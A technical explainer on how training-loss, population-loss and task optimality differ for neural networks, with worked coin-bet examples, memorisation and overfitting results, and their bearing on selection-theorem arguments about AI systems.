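# Training loss, population loss and task performance: three kinds of optimality for neural networks

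## Three meanings of "optimal"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, called the loss, and makes small changes to the parameters to reduce it. Language models are first trained on text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Their loss is usually log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next.

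Researchers call a network "optimal" in three senses. It may have the lowest possible average loss on its training examples, the lowest possible expected loss on new examples from the same source, or the best possible performance on the tasks people use it for. Much theoretical work on AI, especially on AI safety, assumes that training produces optimal or nearly optimal systems, and derives from this what those systems contain or how they behave. For example, it may conclude that they contain a model of their environment, or that they act as if they were maximising some quantity. Such conclusions apply only to systems that are optimal in the sense assumed, and a network can be optimal in one sense without being optimal in the other two.

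### The training-loss optimum

Suppose a source repeatedly emits a symbol, H or T, and each symbol is H with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A learner is given a record of ten symbols, eight of them H, but is not given the probability 0.7. It must output a single number, its forecast probability of H.

In general the training data are a sample S of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), an input and the output that went with it. With a loss function ℓ, the training loss of a predictor f is the plain average

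L(f; S) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

A training-loss optimum is a network with the lowest possible average loss on the training record. In this example the input is uninformative, so the best forecast on the record is the frequency in the record, 0.8. Its training loss is 0.500 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). Forecasting the true probability, 0.7, gives a higher training loss of 0.526 nats.

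The minimum in this example is above zero because the same blank input preceded both H and T. *Interpolation*, fitting every training example exactly, including the noise, requires inputs that distinguish the examples. If each symbol came with a serial number, a flexible enough network could memorise which two numbers went with T and push its training loss arbitrarily close to zero without learning anything about the eleventh symbol.

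### The population-loss optimum

Replace the sample with the distribution P that produced it, and the average with an expectation:

L(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

This is the population loss, which Bottou and Bousquet call the expected risk in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Their benchmark is the function f* that minimises it. For log loss, f* is the true conditional distribution, the actual probability of each output given the input. For the coin, f* is the forecast 0.7, which has a population loss of 0.611. The forecast 0.8, which fits the record best, has a population loss of 0.639.

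The difference of 0.028 is the *excess loss*, which is the population loss minus the lowest possible population loss. The 0.611 that remains at the optimum comes from the coin's randomness, and no predictor can achieve a lower population loss without better inputs. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) splits the loss of language models in the same way. The cross-entropy (expected log loss) equals the Bayes risk, which is the lowest possible loss, plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones. The Bayes risk depends on how much preceding text the model sees, so the population optimum for short contexts is a different predictor from the one for long contexts.

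Nobody can compute L(f; P) directly because P is unknown, so people estimate it on examples held back from training. No real network reaches the minimum of L(f; P) for data as complex as text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model (a language model after its first stage of training, on text alone) that exactly matched an error-free text distribution would make no errors, but that matching it would take prohibitively large amounts of data.

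### The task optimum

A forecast does not yet do anything. To score on a task a system needs a *policy* π, a rule that takes it from what it sees to what it does. Let Q be a distribution over tasks, and let s(π, τ) be the expected score of policy π on task τ under a stated scoring rule. Then the quantity to maximise is

V(π; Q) = E[s(π, τ)], with τ drawn from Q,

and a task optimum is a policy with the highest achievable V. None of the three specifications contains the others. Training loss needs a sample and a loss function; population loss needs a distribution and a loss function; task performance needs tasks and a scoring rule. Someone who knows P and ℓ perfectly still has no idea what a wrong answer costs.

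Suppose the task is an optional bet on H. A correct bet gains 1, a wrong bet loses 3, and abstaining gains 0. If H has probability p, the average payoff from betting is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. Someone who trusts the forecast of 0.8 expects to gain 0.2 per round and bets, but loses 0.2 per round on average because the true probability is 0.7. Someone who uses 0.7 abstains, which is the best available policy.

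A system with a correct forecast can also lose if it acts by sampling from its own probabilities, as many systems do and as language models commonly do when generating text. Suppose the system holds the correct probability of 0.7 and draws H with that probability, betting when it draws H and abstaining otherwise. It bets in 70% of rounds and loses an average of 0.2 per bet, or 0.14 per round. It therefore falls short of the task optimum even though its forecast is at the population optimum.

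| Forecast, and how the system uses it | Training loss | Population loss | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, bets when the forecast favours it | 0.500 | 0.639 | −0.20 |
| 0.7, bets when the forecast favours it (so abstains) | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.7, samples its bets | 0.526 | 0.611 | −0.14 |

These payoffs come from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which proposes stating the scoring rule in the question itself. For example, if the question states that a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With a penalty of L points, the threshold is L/(1 + L). Most benchmarks have no penalty, so the threshold is zero and abstaining is never the best reply. Two tests with identical questions can therefore have different optimal policies. If a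 model cannot tell which rule applies, no single policy will be best under all of them unless the model is always correct.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions under the 75% threshold rule. Every one scored below a policy of always abstaining, by between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question. When forced to answer, the models were right on only 35–61% of the questions, so, as Moon notes, a negative score doesn't show how much of the failure comes from not knowing the answers and how much from deciding badly when to answer. The coin example illustrates both failures, with a wrong forecast used sensibly and a correct forecast used badly.

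The task can also shift away from the data. The *deployment distribution* consists of the inputs and situations a network encounters in use, including those its own outputs bring about. If H has probability 0.9 in deployment, a bet is worth +0.6 on average. The policy based on the forecast of 0.7, which was exactly right for P, abstains and misses this gain, while the policy based on the unlucky forecast of 0.8 bets and is optimal. If the probability shifts only to 0.74, the forecast of 0.7 becomes inaccurate, but abstaining is still optimal.

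### Regret

*Regret* is the shortfall of a policy's score from the best achievable score on the same task:

regret(π, τ) = max s(π′, τ) − s(π, τ), with the maximum over all permitted policies π′.

For the original coin the best achievable score is 0, so the policy that bets on 0.8 has a regret of 0.2 and the sampler has a regret of 0.14. These values depend on which policies are permitted. A player who could see each symbol in advance would bet only on H and earn 0.7 per round, and measured against that player even the abstainer has a regret of 0.7. The usual benchmark is the best policy without foresight.

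With several tasks, a bound on regret can hold for every task in the family (worst-case regret) or only on average over a distribution of tasks (average-case regret), and the two can rank policies in opposite orders. For example, a player may face a coin that lands H with probability 0.7 or one that lands H with probability 0.9, without knowing which is in play. Always abstaining has a regret of 0 on the 0.7 coin and 0.6 on the 0.9 coin, while always betting has regrets of 0.2 and 0 respectively. If the 0.7 coin is in play nine times in ten, abstaining has the lower average regret, 0.06 against 0.18, but the higher worst-case regret, 0.6 against 0.2. A policy can therefore have low average regret and still do badly on a rare task, so a low average does not establish the worst-case bound that some theorems need.

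### Where the excess loss comes from

Training can leave a network short of the population optimum for several reasons, and Bottou and Bousquet separate them by placing two reference points between the trained network f̃ and f*. One is f_F, the predictor with the lowest population loss in the family F of functions that the architecture can express. The other is f_S, the predictor in the same family with the lowest training loss. The excess loss is then the sum of three differences, each of them in population loss:

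- *approximation error*, L(f_F; P) − L(f*; P), between the best network in the family and the population optimum;
- *estimation error*, L(f_S; P) − L(f_F; P), between the training-loss optimum and the best network in the family;
- *optimisation error*, L(f̃; P) − L(f_S; P), between the network that training actually delivers and the training-loss optimum.

In the coin example, a learner that can forecast any probability has no approximation error, because it can forecast 0.7. A learner restricted to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 has an approximation error of 0.006, because its best available forecast is 0.75. If the unrestricted learner forecasts 0.8, its excess loss is 0.028, all of which is estimation error.

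Optimisation error behaves less intuitively. Suppose training starts at 0.5, moves upwards towards 0.8, and somebody stops it at 0.7. The training loss is still above its minimum, yet the population loss is at its lowest, and the optimisation term is −0.028. Finishing the job would have made the predictor worse. This is luck on a single sample, whereas Bottou and Bousquet take averages over random training sets and, for their bounds, assume a loss that cannot grow without limit. (Log loss can. About one record in 35 consists of ten H's in a row; the best forecast on that record is 1, and the first T then costs infinitely much.)

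Their general finding still supports the same conclusion. Training loss only approximates population loss, so minimising it very accurately has little benefit. When computing time is the limit, it is often better to optimise roughly and process more examples. In their analysis, stochastic gradient methods, which update the parameters on one example at a time, are the worst at minimising training loss but the best at reducing population loss. A larger family F lowers approximation error but raises estimation error, unless the amount of data also grows.

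Research on scaling language models uses a similar split. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) divides the loss into three terms: the Bayes risk, one that depends on the number of parameters, and one for having trained on a finite amount of text in a single pass. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same form to diffusion language models, with the entropy of the data as a lower bound that no model reaches.

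If all these terms are zero, the network is at the population optimum, but it may still fall short of a task optimum. The decomposition does not measure that gap because it includes neither the tasks nor the scoring rule.

### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the name *selection theorem* to any result about which "type signatures" of agents a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. An agent's type signature covers its main components (such as a world model or a goal), what passes between those components and the environment, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. The selection process can be natural selection, machine-learning training or a market that bankrupts bad traders. Selection theorems are attractive because they are general. If every system that scores well enough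 in some setting must have a certain structure, we can expect that structure in systems nobody has built yet, whatever their architecture.

johnswentworth deliberately keeps the definition loose about what counts as scoring well. A theorem can state a property of optima, of "broad" optima, of "most" optima, or of optima under one particular selection pressure, and it need not mention selection at all. Coherence theorems, his standard example, don't mention it. They show that a strategy which does not amount to maximising expected utility does worse than some alternative, and the reader has to add the step that selection will find that alternative. Applying a selection theorem to a real network therefore also requires the premise that training reaches the optimum the theorem is about. People often take less care over this premise than over the theorem. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an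 introduction to the idea, says that many people invoke coherence theorems without checking that the assumptions apply.

Theorems about agents concern policies, but a population-loss optimum is a predictor. In a review under johnswentworth's post, DragonGod objected on roughly these grounds that results about agents may be of little use for understanding base language models. DragonGod proposed studying whatever optimisation produces, whether or not it is an agent.

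The coin example also gives a small selection theorem. One bet reveals little about a policy's model of the world, because abstaining at a penalty of 3 is optimal for any probability of H up to 0.75. If we offer the same bet at every possible penalty L, an optimal policy accepts when L/(1 + L) is below the true probability of H and declines when it is above. An observer who sees the policy accept at a penalty of 2.3 and decline at 2.4 can conclude, without looking inside the system, that H has a probability between 0.697 and 0.706. If the policy is only nearly optimal, with a regret of at most 0.05 on each bet, the value of L/(1 + L) at which it switches can lie anywhere from 0.684 to 0.714, so the inference is less precise but still useful.

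That procedure works because it assumes the system performs optimally on the task over a rich family of bets. For the learner at the training-loss optimum, the same procedure recovers 0.8, which describes the ten recorded symbols. The system that samples its bets from a correct 0.7 has no switching point, because it bets in 70% of rounds whatever the penalty.

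## What a perfect fit to the training set determines

The learner in the coin example adjusts a single number, so the ten recorded symbols give it only one training-loss optimum, 0.8. But when a network has more parameters than training examples, many settings of its parameters reach the lowest possible training loss, and the resulting networks can give different outputs for any input outside the training set.

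### Many functions with the same training loss

Take a training set of four examples, with inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 and outputs equal to the inputs. The function f(x) = x fits them perfectly. A lookup table that stores the four pairs and outputs 0 for everything else fits them equally well, and so does

f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all four training inputs. At x = 4 the straight line gives 4, the table gives 0, and the polynomial gives 4 + 24c, which can be any number at all. All of them have a training loss of zero.

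A perfect fit to the training set also doesn't determine what a network computes internally. Two networks can give identical outputs on the training set even if one computes the general rule in its hidden layers and the other has a separate detector for each training example. A selection theorem that assumed only a perfect fit therefore couldn't establish that a network has a world model or a goal. It would need another assumption, such as a limit on the network's size, because a network too small to store its examples one by one can fit them only by using some regularity they share.

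A network does not have to be very large to store examples one by one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any outputs, whether or not they follow a pattern, on n different inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses d weights to turn each input into a single number, different for every input. Each example then gets its own hidden unit, whose output is zero up to a threshold just below that example's number and rises steadily above it. Starting from the example with the lowest number, we set each unit's output weight so that the network's output is correct on that unit's example. Later weights don't change the network's output on earlier examples, because the units they belong to output zero there.

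*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs zero-loss weights for deep networks without training, when there are no more training examples than input dimensions. Its bound on the test error depends on how far each test example lies from the nearest training example, so it guarantees little about inputs unlike the training data.

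### The random-label experiments

A construction on paper doesn't show that ordinary training would ever find such a fit. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving every training image a random label and then training standard image classifiers on the result, with the same settings as for the true labels. They used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes). These are the error rates without explicit regularisation, meaning without added penalties or other measures against overfitting:

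| Training labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true | 0% | 14.25% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0% | 90.22% |
| ImageNet, true | 0.47% | 40.20% |
| ImageNet, random | 4.80% | 99.89% |

Random guessing has an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 networks share an architecture, an optimiser, a set of images and a training error of zero, yet the one trained on random labels is no better than guessing, while the other is useful. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. When the experimenters corrupted only some of the labels, the network still fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

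These networks are old and small by current standards, but the point doesn't depend on scale. At the time, the result was a problem for theories that attributed good test performance to the network family's limited capacity, because the same family could fit pure noise.

The experiment also separates the training-loss optimum from the population-loss optimum. If labels are random, the population-loss optimum ignores the image and gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10%, for a log loss of 2.30 nats. A network that has memorised random labels may be confident about new images. If it puts 99% on one class and divides the rest equally among the other nine, its expected loss on a new image is about 6.1 nats.

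### Log loss can have no finite minimum

With log loss, a network that classifies every training example correctly can usually still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. For example, a classifier with one weight w might give an input x a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) of being positive. If the training set consists of +1, labelled positive, and −1, labelled negative, the training loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10. Increasing w always lowers the loss, so no finite weight minimises it.

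Data are *linearly separable* if some flat boundary puts all the positive examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent with a small enough step size trains a linear classifier on such data, the length of the weight vector grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. They also proved that the vector's direction converges to that of the *maximum-margin* separator, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

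An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about it. Once the weights are large, only the examples nearest the boundary still contribute significantly, so they determine the direction of the weight vector. That direction determines which class each input gets, while the vector's length affects only the classifier's confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts separable classification, where the limiting direction is the meaningful thing to study, with linear regression, which has a set of finite solutions.

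The direction converges much more slowly than the training loss. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the error in the direction is typically of order 1/log t, so the classifier can keep changing long after the loss has become negligible.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and tracked its performance on held-out validation images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation log loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network misclassified fewer images but became much more confident in its remaining errors.

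The one-weight classifier shows how this can happen. Imagine that in the population 10% of the labels go the other way, and that the training sample happened to include none of these exceptions. The error rate is then 10% for every positive w. The population log loss is

0.9·log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1·log(1 + e^w),

which has its minimum of 0.325 at w = 2.2, where the classifier is 90% confident. At w = 10 it is 1.00. Training drives w past the population optimum and never stops, because the sample contains nothing to penalise overconfidence.

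Soudry and colleagues conclude from their result that people should watch the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but someone who uses the probabilities, as in the optional bet on the coin, would be worse off with the later network. The theorem covers linear classifiers and a few restricted cases of deeper networks, so the CIFAR-10 run illustrates the effect in a deep network but does not prove it.

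### Noise and the kinds of overfitting

If the labels contain no noise, the true function fits the training set perfectly. The only difficulty is that many other functions do too, with the same training loss. Label noise makes a perfect fit conflict with the population optimum. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the population optimum gives the true class a probability of 90% everywhere, so it disagrees with about a tenth of the training labels. A perfect fit has to reproduce those wrong labels, and the harm depends on how the function behaves near the mislabeled examples.

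Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify overfitting by what happens to the expected population loss as the training set grows without limit:

- in *benign* overfitting it converges to the lowest possible population loss;
- in *tempered* overfitting it converges to something worse, but still finite (in regression) or better than guessing (in classification);
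- in *catastrophic* overfitting it grows without bound, or ends up no better than guessing.

The terms describe a learning procedure over ever larger training sets. A single trained network is not benign or catastrophic in this sense.

Copying the label of the nearest training example is a tempered procedure. If 10% of labels are flipped, the copied label is wrong 10% of the time, and so is the label of a new example. The two disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, however large the training set, while the lowest possible error is 10%. Taking a vote among several neighbours, whose number grows slowly with the training set, reduces the error to 10% in the limit, but the procedure no longer fits every training example.

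A perfect fit can still be benign. Some smoothing methods produce a function that follows the true function almost everywhere, with spikes at the noisy examples so narrow that they affect almost no new inputs. A perfect fit can also be catastrophic, as when a single polynomial forced through a growing number of noisy points swings more and more wildly between them.

Mallinar and colleagues calculate how much a perfect fit to noisy data harms kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Each similarity function has a series of eigenvalues, which measure how readily the method fits increasingly intricate patterns. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−α), with α above 1 and no regularisation, the squared error on fresh examples converges to ασ², where σ² is the noise variance and the lowest possible error. For the Laplace kernel, a common choice,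 α is (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional data, so the error exceeds the minimum by half the noise variance in two dimensions and a tenth of it in ten. The derivation uses non-rigorous approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agree with it closely.

For deep networks the evidence is experimental. Mallinar and colleagues trained image classifiers to fit partly flipped labels perfectly. As the training set grew, the test error levelled off above the optimum, a pattern called tempered overfitting, and the plateau was higher when more labels were flipped. Networks that they stopped training early came close to benign behaviour, in which the test error approaches the optimum as the training set grows.

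A smaller experiment shows the change happening within one run. The correct output was always 1, plus random noise, and the network soon came close to the lowest possible test error. Once its training error dropped below the noise level, it could improve on the training set only by fitting the noise, and its test error rose for the rest of training. These experiments used data sets of moderate size at most, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks would behave differently on other tasks.

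### Inductive bias

Many functions fit the training set perfectly, and which one training produces depends on *inductive bias*. Inductive bias is everything in the architecture, starting parameters, optimiser and stopping time that leads training to some of these functions over others.

When a linear regression has more weights than examples and the training inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent started from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Only one perfect fit can be built this way, and it is the one with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector). The loss function does not penalise large weights, so the small norm is due entirely to the optimiser and its starting point.

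Different optimisers can reach different perfect fits. On a simple separable data set, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight, reached zero training error with a boundary that was not the maximum-margin one. This matters because, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes, only some of the directions that classify all the training data correctly generalise well. Large margins give guarantees about new examples that an arbitrary perfect fit lacks.

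It is much harder to say which bias makes a fit good. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller norm does not predict better performance on test data. On images of handwritten digits, the smallest-norm fit had a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error halved to 0.6%, although the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Explicit regularisation was not the main cause of good performance either, since the CIFAR-10 network still classified about 86% of test images correctly with all of it switched off, compared with 89% at best with it on.

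A network can fit its training set perfectly whether it has learned a general rule or performs well only on the training examples. Anyone who claims that it has learned a general rule therefore needs an argument about inductive bias, or evidence from examples outside the training set.

### How far language models are from a perfect fit

All this matters less for large language models if pretraining never comes close to fitting the training set perfectly, and there are good reasons to think it often doesn't.

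If a model sees each text only once, every batch is new when the model meets it. Training computes the loss on the batch first and updates the parameters afterwards, so the parameters fₜ at step t do not depend on the batch (xₜ, yₜ). Provided that the batches come independently from P,

E[ℓ(fₜ(xₜ), yₜ)] = L(fₜ; P).

The "training loss" in the training log is thus an unbiased estimate of population loss at that point in training. Measuring training loss in the sense used here would require running the final model over the whole corpus again. Duplicated texts weaken the argument, because the model has already trained on the first copy when it reaches the second.

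A model could still memorise a text after training on it once, so its storage capacity matters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small models on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them, and their information content is known exactly. The study measured how much a model had stored by how many bits it saved when used to compress the sequences. As the data sets grew, the total stored rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

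Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, so memorisation could lower its average training loss by only about 0.002 bits per token. A perfect fit would have to store the unpredictable part of every token. Even if the best possible predictor left only 1 bit of uncertainty per token (a figure chosen for illustration), this would take 15 trillion bits, about 520 times the estimated capacity. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, this suggests that little of such a model's excess loss is estimation error, and that most comes from the limits of the architecture and unfinished optimisation.

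The estimate is rough. The models in the experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to 8 billion means extrapolating at least 400-fold. Gradient descent may also not have found the best way to store the data, in which case 3.6 is an underestimate. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to a different family of small models and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. But the gap between capacity and corpus is so wide that a fivefold error in either direction wouldn't change the conclusion.

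A second result from Morris and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They fitted a formula for how well an observer can use a model's loss on a passage to tell whether the model was trained on it. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that the observer will do no better than chance on an average passage. The 8-billion-parameter example was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

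A language model can be very far from a perfect fit to its corpus on average and still fit particular documents exactly. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on mostly English text, and the passages it memorised most strongly were those with the rarest words, usually in other languages. It could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

### Repeated passes and small data sets

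The single-pass argument fails once training repeats text, because the parameters then depend on the batch. Repetition is likely to become more common. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, expect the supply of data, rather than computing power, to become the limit on language-model training.

Repeating the training data a few times seems to do little harm. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), validation loss fell throughout training when the models saw their data 4 times, but with 128 repetitions the models trained mainly on next-token prediction clearly overfitted. When Yang and colleagues trained models on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text, validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the minimum in fewer epochs. *Demystifying Training-Time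 Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar turning point, at epoch 16 of 100.

Training for many epochs on a small corpus can greatly increase validation loss. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes a model with 336 million parameters trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.89 nats after about 5 epochs and had risen to 7.61 after 32. This is one run on a tiny corpus, but the result is unsurprising given the estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the model has room for about 160 bits per training token. Identifying a token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 17 bits, so the model could store the whole corpus several times over.

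Yang and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of several independently trained models reduced the late rise in validation loss. With the same amount of compute, four models averaged together had a validation loss 0.16 nats lower than one model twice as wide. This is consistent with many functions agreeing on the training set and differing elsewhere, since averaging partly cancels the errors specific to each model, though not those that come from their shared data.

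Language models come closest to interpolation in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on written-out solutions to reasoning problems. They kept the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how many different examples those updates covered. After one pass over 51,200 examples, the models' top prediction matched the next training token about 76% of the time. After 32 passes over 1,600 examples, it matched 100% of the time on the training examples they checked. Validation loss kept rising as the models approached full memorisation, even though their scores on reasoning benchmarks improved over much of the same range.

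Even these models may not have reached the training-loss optimum. A model's top prediction can be correct at every token even when its assigned probability is well below 1. Further training can then lower the log loss by raising that probability, as in the separable case. This growing confidence may also explain part of the rise in validation loss, but Kopiczko and colleagues did not establish the cause.

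## What minimal expected loss determines, and what near-minimal loss leaves open

Minimal population loss is a stronger condition than a perfect fit to the training set, because it covers every input the source can produce, including those not in the training set. For log loss, we can work out exactly what it determines.

### The exact optimum

Let p(y|x) be the true probability of output y given input x, and let q(y|x) be the probability that the network gives it. The loss on one example is −log q(y|x), which equals −log p(y|x) + log[p(y|x)/q(y|x)]. Averaging both parts over the distribution P gives

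L(q; P) = H(Y|X) + E[KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x))].

The first term is the conditional entropy of the data, the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the input. It doesn't depend on the network. The second term is the excess loss, an average over inputs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)], summed over outputs y.

This divergence is never negative. Since log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, we have −KL = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) ≤ 0, and equality requires q = p.

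A network therefore reaches the minimum only if its outputs equal the true conditional probabilities on every input that has positive probability. In a language model, x is the preceding text and y is the next token. A model at this minimum gives every next token its true probability, so it also generates whole documents with the same frequencies as the source.

Inputs that the source never produces have no weight in the expected loss, so minimizing it doesn't determine the network's answers to them. Suppose the data consist of correct additions of two two-digit numbers. A network with minimal loss gets all 8,100 of them right, but it may give any answer when adding three-digit numbers. Minimal expected loss also leaves open how the network computes its answers, just as a perfect fit to the training set does, because the loss depends only on q.

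The architecture can constrain what an optimal network must represent internally. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward only an internal state. If two histories lead to the same state, the network gives identical outputs on every continuation. When the true probabilities of what follows differ between the histories, at least one of those outputs must be wrong, so an exactly optimal recurrent network has to represent the two histories with different states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, note that this implication is much less obvious for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it need not carry everything forward. Even for a recurrent network, the argument shows only what information the state must contain, not how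 it is encoded.

### Whether gradient descent gets there

None of this guarantees that training reaches the minimum. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) describes whether it does as an open question in basically all practically relevant scenarios. The paper proves that training can fail to reach the minimum in fully connected networks whose activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) is flat over some interval, as the common ReLU function max(z, 0) is for negative z. If the initial weights are random, then with nonzero probability the population loss stays above the lowest value the same network could achieve, however long training lasts. This holds for stochastic gradient descent, Adam and most of their popular variants.

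The proof relies on units that never become active. Take a ReLU unit that computes max(wx + b, 0) for inputs x between 0 and 1. If b and w + b are both negative, the unit outputs zero on every possible input. Its gradient is then zero too, so training never changes it. If a whole layer starts out like this, the network outputs a constant for ever, which cannot be optimal when the average output depends on the input. (When the average output doesn't depend on the input, earlier work cited by Do and colleagues proves that stochastic gradient descent reaches the minimum with probability one.)

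With w and b drawn from a standard normal distribution, a single unit starts out dead with probability 3/8. All the units in a layer of 100 start out dead with probability (3/8)^100, or about 10⁻⁴³, so the theorem may concern an event that never happens in practice. Do and colleagues call the conclusion rather weak because it doesn't quantify the probability. They also prove that the probability of failure approaches one for networks whose depth grows fast enough relative to their width, since each extra layer is another chance for a whole layer to be dead. Neither theorem covers transformers or shows how far above the minimum the loss stays.

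Arguments about trained networks should therefore start from a small excess loss, not from zero.

### What a small excess allows

Suppose the excess loss is ε, and let A be any set of contexts with total probability p. No context can have a negative divergence, so good predictions outside A cannot offset bad ones inside it. The contexts in A contribute p times their average excess, and this cannot be more than ε. Hence

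average excess on A ≤ ε/p.

With ε = 0.01 nats and p = 1 in 10,000, the allowance is 100 nats.

A network can be badly wrong with a much smaller excess than that. If only one answer is possible and the network gives it a probability of 1%, the excess is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Making this mistake on every context in A adds 0.00046 nats to the average loss, less than a twentieth of the 0.01, so a developer watching the loss would hardly notice it.

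The same reasoning limits the errors on common contexts. If ε is 0.01, contexts with an excess above 1 nat can have a total probability of at most 1%. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by KL divergence, implies that the network misplaces on average at most √(ε/2), or about 7%, of its probability. So a near-optimal network is nearly right on typical contexts but may be wrong on rare ones. Whether its errors are in fact concentrated on rare contexts is an empirical question.

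Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so nobody can measure a language model's excess loss on it. Experimenters instead measure excess loss on artificial sources whose optimal predictor they can calculate.

### Belief states in trained networks

A hidden Markov model is a source with a set of hidden states that emits a token each time it moves from one state to the next. Someone who sees only the tokens can predict optimally by tracking a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after token x it becomes

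η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Dividing by the denominator makes the result sum to one.

Belief states contain more information than next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues use the example of a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose two observers join at unknown points. One sees 01 and can tell that the random bit comes next. The other sees 10, so the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should give the next token even odds, but the token after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer and has a 1/4 probability of being 0 for the second.

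Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from two hidden Markov models and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the networks' activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). The first source has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from the final layer. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed. The fit improved as the loss fell during training.

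The second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the belief states recovered from the network matched the true distances with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need for the next token, though the regression found them only when it used all the layers together.

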